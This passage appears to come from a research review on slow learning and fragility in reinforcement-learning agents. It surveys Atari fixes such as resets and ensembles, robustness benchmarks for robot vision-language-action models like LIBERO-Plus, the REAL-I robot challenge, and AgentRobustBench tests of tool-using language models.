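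Resets don't always help much. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* tested them in four Atari games and found a clear improvement in *Alien* but modest effects in the other three, perhaps because a reset also destroys useful learning. Raising the replay ratio from 1 to 4 helped in *Alien* and *Amidar*, but a ratio of 8 could hurt performance. In *Breakout*, low ratios worked best.

The same study describes a feedback loop in the value estimates. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action in similar situations, including the one that comes next. The next update then tends to treat that action as the best choice there, which raises the first estimate again. If this continued indefinitely for a reward of $r$, the estimate would approach $r/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 1 would be valued at nearly 100. A constraint that breaks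 the loop clearly helped in *Alien*, but it made less difference in the other games and sometimes did slight harm.

Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's value estimates less noisy by training five copies of the network and averaging their estimates. This raised the IQM on Atari 100k from 0.84 to 0.96. Their BBF score is below the published one because they used a replay ratio of 2 to save computing power. A single network about as large as the five combined scored 0.72. The five copies took eight times as much computation as BBF, but no more experience.

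None of these changes gives the agent new information about which inputs matter. The agent sees the same screens and still learns faster, so at least some of the slow learning must have a separate cause.

An agent can recover fully from primacy bias and become excellent at the one game it plays without learning to handle any other version, because its training doesn't require it to. That counts against a common cause, even though primacy bias and fragility can both be described as overfitting, one to the agent's early data and the other to its training environment. Some remedies do overlap. BBF penalises large weights, and a similar penalty improved scores on new CoinRun levels. ANF's movable connections also seem to preserve plasticity, since they quickly reattached to the useful readings after each shuffle.

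### Fragile agents with plenty of experience

Fragility doesn't seem to be just unfinished learning, because more experience should then reduce it, and in *Amidar* it didn't. The agents that Blüml and colleagues tested were fragile even after the full training budget, and those in the maze with the coloured signal became less robust as they improved.

The CoinRun results separate slow learning from fragility more clearly. Training on more levels nearly closed the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones without any extra training steps, so the agents needed more varied experience rather than a larger amount of it.

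Some remedies for fragility also slow learning. Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents, for example, learned more slowly when colours were randomised during training. A faster learner therefore isn't necessarily more robust. Slow learning and fragility could still have a common cause, though, because the changing colours make the training task harder.

### Measuring both in the same agent

A few of the studies already discussed allow a rough comparison of learning speed and fragility, since an agent's score after a fixed amount of training partly reflects how fast it learns. The strongest support for a common cause comes from Derstroff and colleagues. When they switched to relative coordinates, agents scored higher on the original games, and their scores dropped much less on changed ones.

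The sparse attention policies that Horsch and colleagues tested learned faster than unmasked attention policies in both *Dodgeball* and *Maze*, but they kept more of their training score on unseen levels only in *Dodgeball*. They kept 83% in *Dodgeball*, compared with 72% for the unmasked policies, and 55% in *Maze*, compared with 84%.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* gets good results with its method on both Atari 100k and unseen Procgen levels. But it trains separate agents for the two benchmarks, so the results can't show whether an agent that learned one game quickly would also cope with changes to it.

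A better experiment would compare agents at the same level of skill. If two agents train for the same time, the faster learner will be more skilled when the test begins, and that alone could explain a difference in how far their scores fall. Researchers could stop training each agent when it first reaches a chosen score, record how many steps it took, and then change its observations.

HalfCheetah with 90% noise would be a good first test, because both ordinary TD3 and the ANF version can reach a return of about 9,000. Researchers could stop training each agent at that score, then increase the amplitude of the noise without changing the real readings. If the ANF agents reached 9,000 sooner and also lost less of their return under the stronger noise, that would be direct evidence that difficulty in ignoring inputs causes both slow learning and fragility.

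The same design could test the opposing view on Atari. Researchers would train BBF with and without resets, stop both versions at the same score, and test them on the changed games in HackAtari. If primacy bias is a separate problem, resets should reduce the number of training steps needed without changing how far scores drop on the changed games. If variety protects agents but slows learning, a third group trained on varied versions of each game would need more steps, but its scores would drop less.

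## Do large pretrained models still fail when inputs change?

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and trained on a single game or simulated scene. Vision-language-action models are large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Their developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, train it on demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

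If agents fail because their training varies too little, pretraining on internet pictures should help. These pictures show cups of many colours and kitchens in many kinds of light, so a pretrained model should have some of the knowledge that helped Dubey and colleagues' human players. But the last stage of training often covers only a few scenes, and the model may learn to depend on their details. Most of these models learn by imitation, so their failures are only indirect evidence about deep RL.

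### Seven changes to a robot's task

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO's simulated household tasks and on versions of them with one thing changed. Nine had learned to control the robot only by imitation, and the tenth, RIPT-VLA, also had a stage of reinforcement learning. On the unchanged tasks, the models succeeded between 76.5% and 97.6% of the time. The table shows the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, with the ten models weighted equally.

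| What changed | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, angle or field of view of the main camera | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Robot arm's starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Extra objects, or the target object moved | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Textures of the table and surroundings | 23 | 3 | 65 |

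The better models still performed well with new surfaces and lighting, which would make sense if pretraining supplied visual variety. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when the textures changed. But pretraining can't be the whole reason, because the original OpenVLA lost 72.1 points when the lighting changed.

Much of the difference came from a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues changed the main camera's view, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time and the version without one 16.8%. The wrist camera's images still resemble those from training when only the main camera moves, so here an additional input made the policy more robust. This is some evidence against the view that agents fail because they use too many inputs.

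Fei and colleagues also credit diverse training data, citing π0 and π0-fast, two models from the company Physical Intelligence, as examples. Their own results are mixed. When the camera changed, π0-fast lost the least of all ten models, but π0 lost 78.4 points. π0 also lost more than any other model when the arm started in a new pose.

### Following the scene instead of the instruction

The models seemed fairly robust to reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues suspected that some were barely using the instruction. When they replaced it with an empty one, OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and dropped substantially only on the group with the longest tasks. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original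 task.

This is the CoinRun problem in a much larger network. During training, the scene alone was enough to identify the task, so a model could succeed without using the instruction. Pretraining on text had made the model able to understand the instruction, but fine-tuning did little to make it use that ability. The models seem to have relied on object positions in the same way. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm to five of the ten models, while moving the target object caused large drops in performance.

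Later models have the same weakness. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Pro, another set of changed tasks. π0.5, a successor to π0 that learned LIBERO by imitation, succeeded 0.75% of the time when the task changed but the scene stayed the same, and 20.8% of the time when objects had swapped places. A reasoning model trained in simulation reached about 57% on both. But on the other two kinds of change, π0.5 scored about 96%, while the reasoning model scored 73.3% and 60.2%.

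### Higher scores and different weaknesses

The leading models now score about the same on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six of them, and their average scores were all between 96.5% and 98.1%. LIBERO-Plus, which contains 10,030 changed tasks, still shows differences between the leading models.

Fei and colleagues first tried a form of domain randomisation. They collected more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives success rates in per cent for the resulting model, for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of ordinary tasks, and for two later models that learned by imitation without altered scenes, one from IndustrialVLA-Bench and one from *Leap-VLA* (2026).

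| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Textures | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 67.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on altered scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 79.5 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 69.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 (without wording changes) |

Training on altered scenes almost solved the camera problem but left the arm's starting pose as the main weakness. Leap-VLA has nearly the same overall score as the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, but it copes better with a moved camera or arm and much worse with new lighting and textures. *Leap-VLA* suggests that the model relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images.

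Other 2026 models score higher overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, down from 96.75% on the ordinary tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, with 96.2% when the arm starts in a new pose, but finds that viewpoint changes remain a problem. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.8% for PatchWAM, which adapts an image-generating network to predict the robot's next actions together with the image that should result. It also learns by imitation, and its score depends partly on additional altered training data.

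Comparisons between these papers are rough. According to *Flex-π* (2026), the released LIBERO-Plus code adds details such as camera identifiers to the instruction, even for the six kinds of change that shouldn't affect its wording. Some papers, such as *ELMO* (2026), remove this text, so two papers may give the same model different instructions. A high total score also doesn't guarantee success on a newer test. On the longest tasks in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), LingBot-VA's score fell from 95% to 36% when the camera's position changed.

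### The arm that wasn't needed

Simulated changes may be harsher or milder than those a robot encounters at a new site. The REAL-I challenge, held at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, gives some idea of the difference. Teams trained policies for the same two-armed humanoid robot from a fixed set of demonstrations. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods of three teams, all of which used imitation.

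The final repeated the previous round's tasks at a new location. The lighting, table layout, robot calibration and object positions differed slightly, though the organisers had not intended to change anything. The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, used π0.5. At the new site, the team's policy from the previous round performed much worse than versions fine-tuned on about a hundred local demonstrations.

In demonstrations of some tasks that needed only one arm, the other arm stayed almost still, so its joint readings barely varied. If something moved the unused arm slightly at test time, the policy received readings unlike any in its training, and its predictions for the working arm could go wrong too. In NUS-CLEAR's simulation experiments, small disturbances to the unused arm could eventually destabilise the whole policy, and in some cases the robot collapsed.

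NUS-CLEAR removed the unused arm's joint readings and its camera view, and stopped the policy from predicting that arm's movements. Another team, Deeptouch.ai, made a similar change. Both found that it helped, but the report gives no success rates with and without it. The teams also removed inputs and outputs together, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping the arm still. Small errors in the predicted movements can make an idle arm drift until it blocks a camera or hits something.

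Even so, the failure closely fits the second explanation, because the task didn't depend on the unused arm and nothing in training taught the policy to ignore it. The first explanation also fits, since demonstrations with the unused arm in many positions might have taught the policy to ignore it. Here the engineers knew which inputs to remove, whereas *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) proposes a method that learns a mask from the demonstrations.

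Pretrained models may not need much of their visual input either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *POKE*, kept only 32 of the 512 pieces of visual information that OpenVLA-OFT receives, choosing those that most influenced its actions. Success on ordinary LIBERO fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. But they discarded the rest after the network's first few layers, so the 32 they kept could already have contained information from the others.

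### Reinforcement learning and imitation compared

An agent trained by imitation learns only from what its demonstrators did. If a small mistake takes it somewhere they never went, it has no example to follow, and its next mistake may be larger. Trial and error should help, because an agent that learns from its own attempts also practices recovering from its mistakes.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested this by training two versions of OpenVLA on a simulated task in which a robot arm puts an object into a container. They trained one version by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations, enough that adding more no longer helped. They trained the other by imitation on 140 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with PPO, using a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. They varied the table,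 the object and the objects' positions while training both versions.

The two versions performed about equally well under the training conditions. On unseen objects and tables, the PPO version's success rate was 42.6% higher in relative terms. Liu and colleagues then separated the kinds of change:

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| New tables, overlaid textures, image noise | About equal |
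| New objects, containers and wording | PPO better, notably with new objects |
| New positions or starting pose, or an object moved during the task | PPO much better |

The researchers' recordings suggest why. The imitator stayed close to the efficient paths in its demonstrations, while the PPO version had moved through much more of the workspace and turned its gripper in more directions. The PPO version learned to try again after a failed grasp, whereas the imitator carried on as if it were holding the object. But neither version could change the table's appearance by acting, just as a CoinRun agent could not move the coin, so trial and error did not show PPO a wider range of visual appearances.

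The experiment covers one simulated task, and a motion planner produced all the demonstrations. Human demonstrations might have included more mistakes and recoveries, which would narrow the gap.

RL has helped less when the training scenes stay fixed. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) took a π0.5 model that had learned LIBERO by imitation and trained it further with PPO, rewarding success on the same instructions and scenes. On every test that swapped objects or changed the task, the model stayed within four points of its score before PPO. A model that ignored its instruction would still have earned the full reward in training, so PPO had no signal to correct this. Similarly, in LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA had an extra stage of RL but scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT on every kind of change.

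RL can also train a separate planner to direct a robot model whose weights stay fixed. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) took this approach and had the highest overall LIBERO-Plus score among the compared methods that did not train on the benchmark's altered scenes.

### Language models that use tools

Language-model agents receive text instead of camera images and act by calling software tools, for example to search a database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, eleven of which had learned tool use partly by RL. They started from 199 short tasks and applied 22 kinds of change, each based on a documented failure. They grouped the changes by which part of the decision problem they alter, much as Wibowo and colleagues do in their taxonomy.

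| Part that changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the user's request | Under 5 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | A label that makes the wrong tool look cheap or fast | About 40 |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 |

The "reward" changes in this test also count as changed observations, in the wider sense used for the other agents. They consist of misleading text in tool names and descriptions, which the agent reads along with everything else, and they don't alter how Zhou and colleagues score it. They did more damage than anything else in the test, so changed observations are a bigger problem for language models than the results first suggest. The most common error was to choose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description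 listed a higher cost. A model trained on a great deal of text can handle spelling mistakes, but it has also learned that names are usually accurate.

The study also allows a comparison of training methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the reported losses, which have margins of error of about seven points.

| Further training | Unchanged tasks | Changed wording | Misleading labels | Tool errors |
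|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Supervised (imitation) | 59.8 | 57.9 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| RL | 63.8 | 61.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| RL on altered tasks | 64.3 | 63.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

As in the robot experiment, the RL and supervised models were about equally robust to a changed presentation, but the RL model did much better when something went wrong during the task. The untrained model recovered from tool errors at least as well as the RL model, so RL seems to have preserved this ability rather than created it, while supervised training almost destroyed it.

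The last row shows the effect of more varied training tasks. Zhou and colleagues altered the wording, tools and labels in the tasks but never included a tool error, and the model still got better at handling such errors, giving up less often after a failed call. The scoring favours persistence, since an agent earns credit only if its next turn contains a correct call. After an authentication error, for instance, a sensible agent might ask the user for a password instead of trying again, and the benchmark would count that as a failure.

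### Does scale solve the problem or move it?

The main evidence that scale helps is how quickly scores have risen. Among models given no extra training, the best that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus, and PatchWAM reached 91.8% a year later. Broad pretraining also seems to have almost eliminated the failures that some changes cause. Rewording a request barely affects a language model, and several robot models perform almost as well with a new tabletop. The Atari agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had no comparable pretraining.

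But model size explains little of the improvement on LIBERO-Plus. PatchWAM combines an image network and a text network with about four billion parameters each. OpenVLA, built around a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 15.6%. Most of that gap must come from differences in cameras, training data and design. *ΔWAM* also reports that it achieved its gains without the large-scale robot pretraining that several competitors use.

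In comparisons within one family of models, the larger ones were not reliably more robust. In AgentRobustBench, the LoopTool model with 32 billion parameters was more accurate on unchanged tasks than the one with 8 billion (77.9% versus 71.4%), but it lost more points to misleading labels (50.9 versus 42.9) and to tool errors (39.6 versus 29.6). The MUA-RL models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 40.1, 33.4 and 39.7 points to misleading labels. The only closed model in the study was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

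On balance, the evidence suggests that pretraining reduces the problem and changes where the remaining failures occur. Leap-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT reach similar total scores with opposite weaknesses, and the reasoning model on LIBERO-Pro improved on changed tasks but got worse elsewhere. The remaining failures often come from a correlation in the fine-tuning data, such as a scene that always goes with one instruction or an arm that never moves. More pretraining doesn't remove such a correlation, though it may give the model other inputs to use once someone does.

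A small model can do better than a large one when conditions vary little. In the REAL-I final, the only full score on a single task went to a small policy that Deeptouch.ai had trained from scratch, by imitation, on 1,000 demonstrations of passing a bottle from one hand to the other. Pretraining may be more useful when a policy has to work at a new site. NUS-CLEAR adapted to the new site with about a tenth as many demonstrations as it had used in the previous round, although those earlier demonstrations may have helped as much as π0.5's pretraining.
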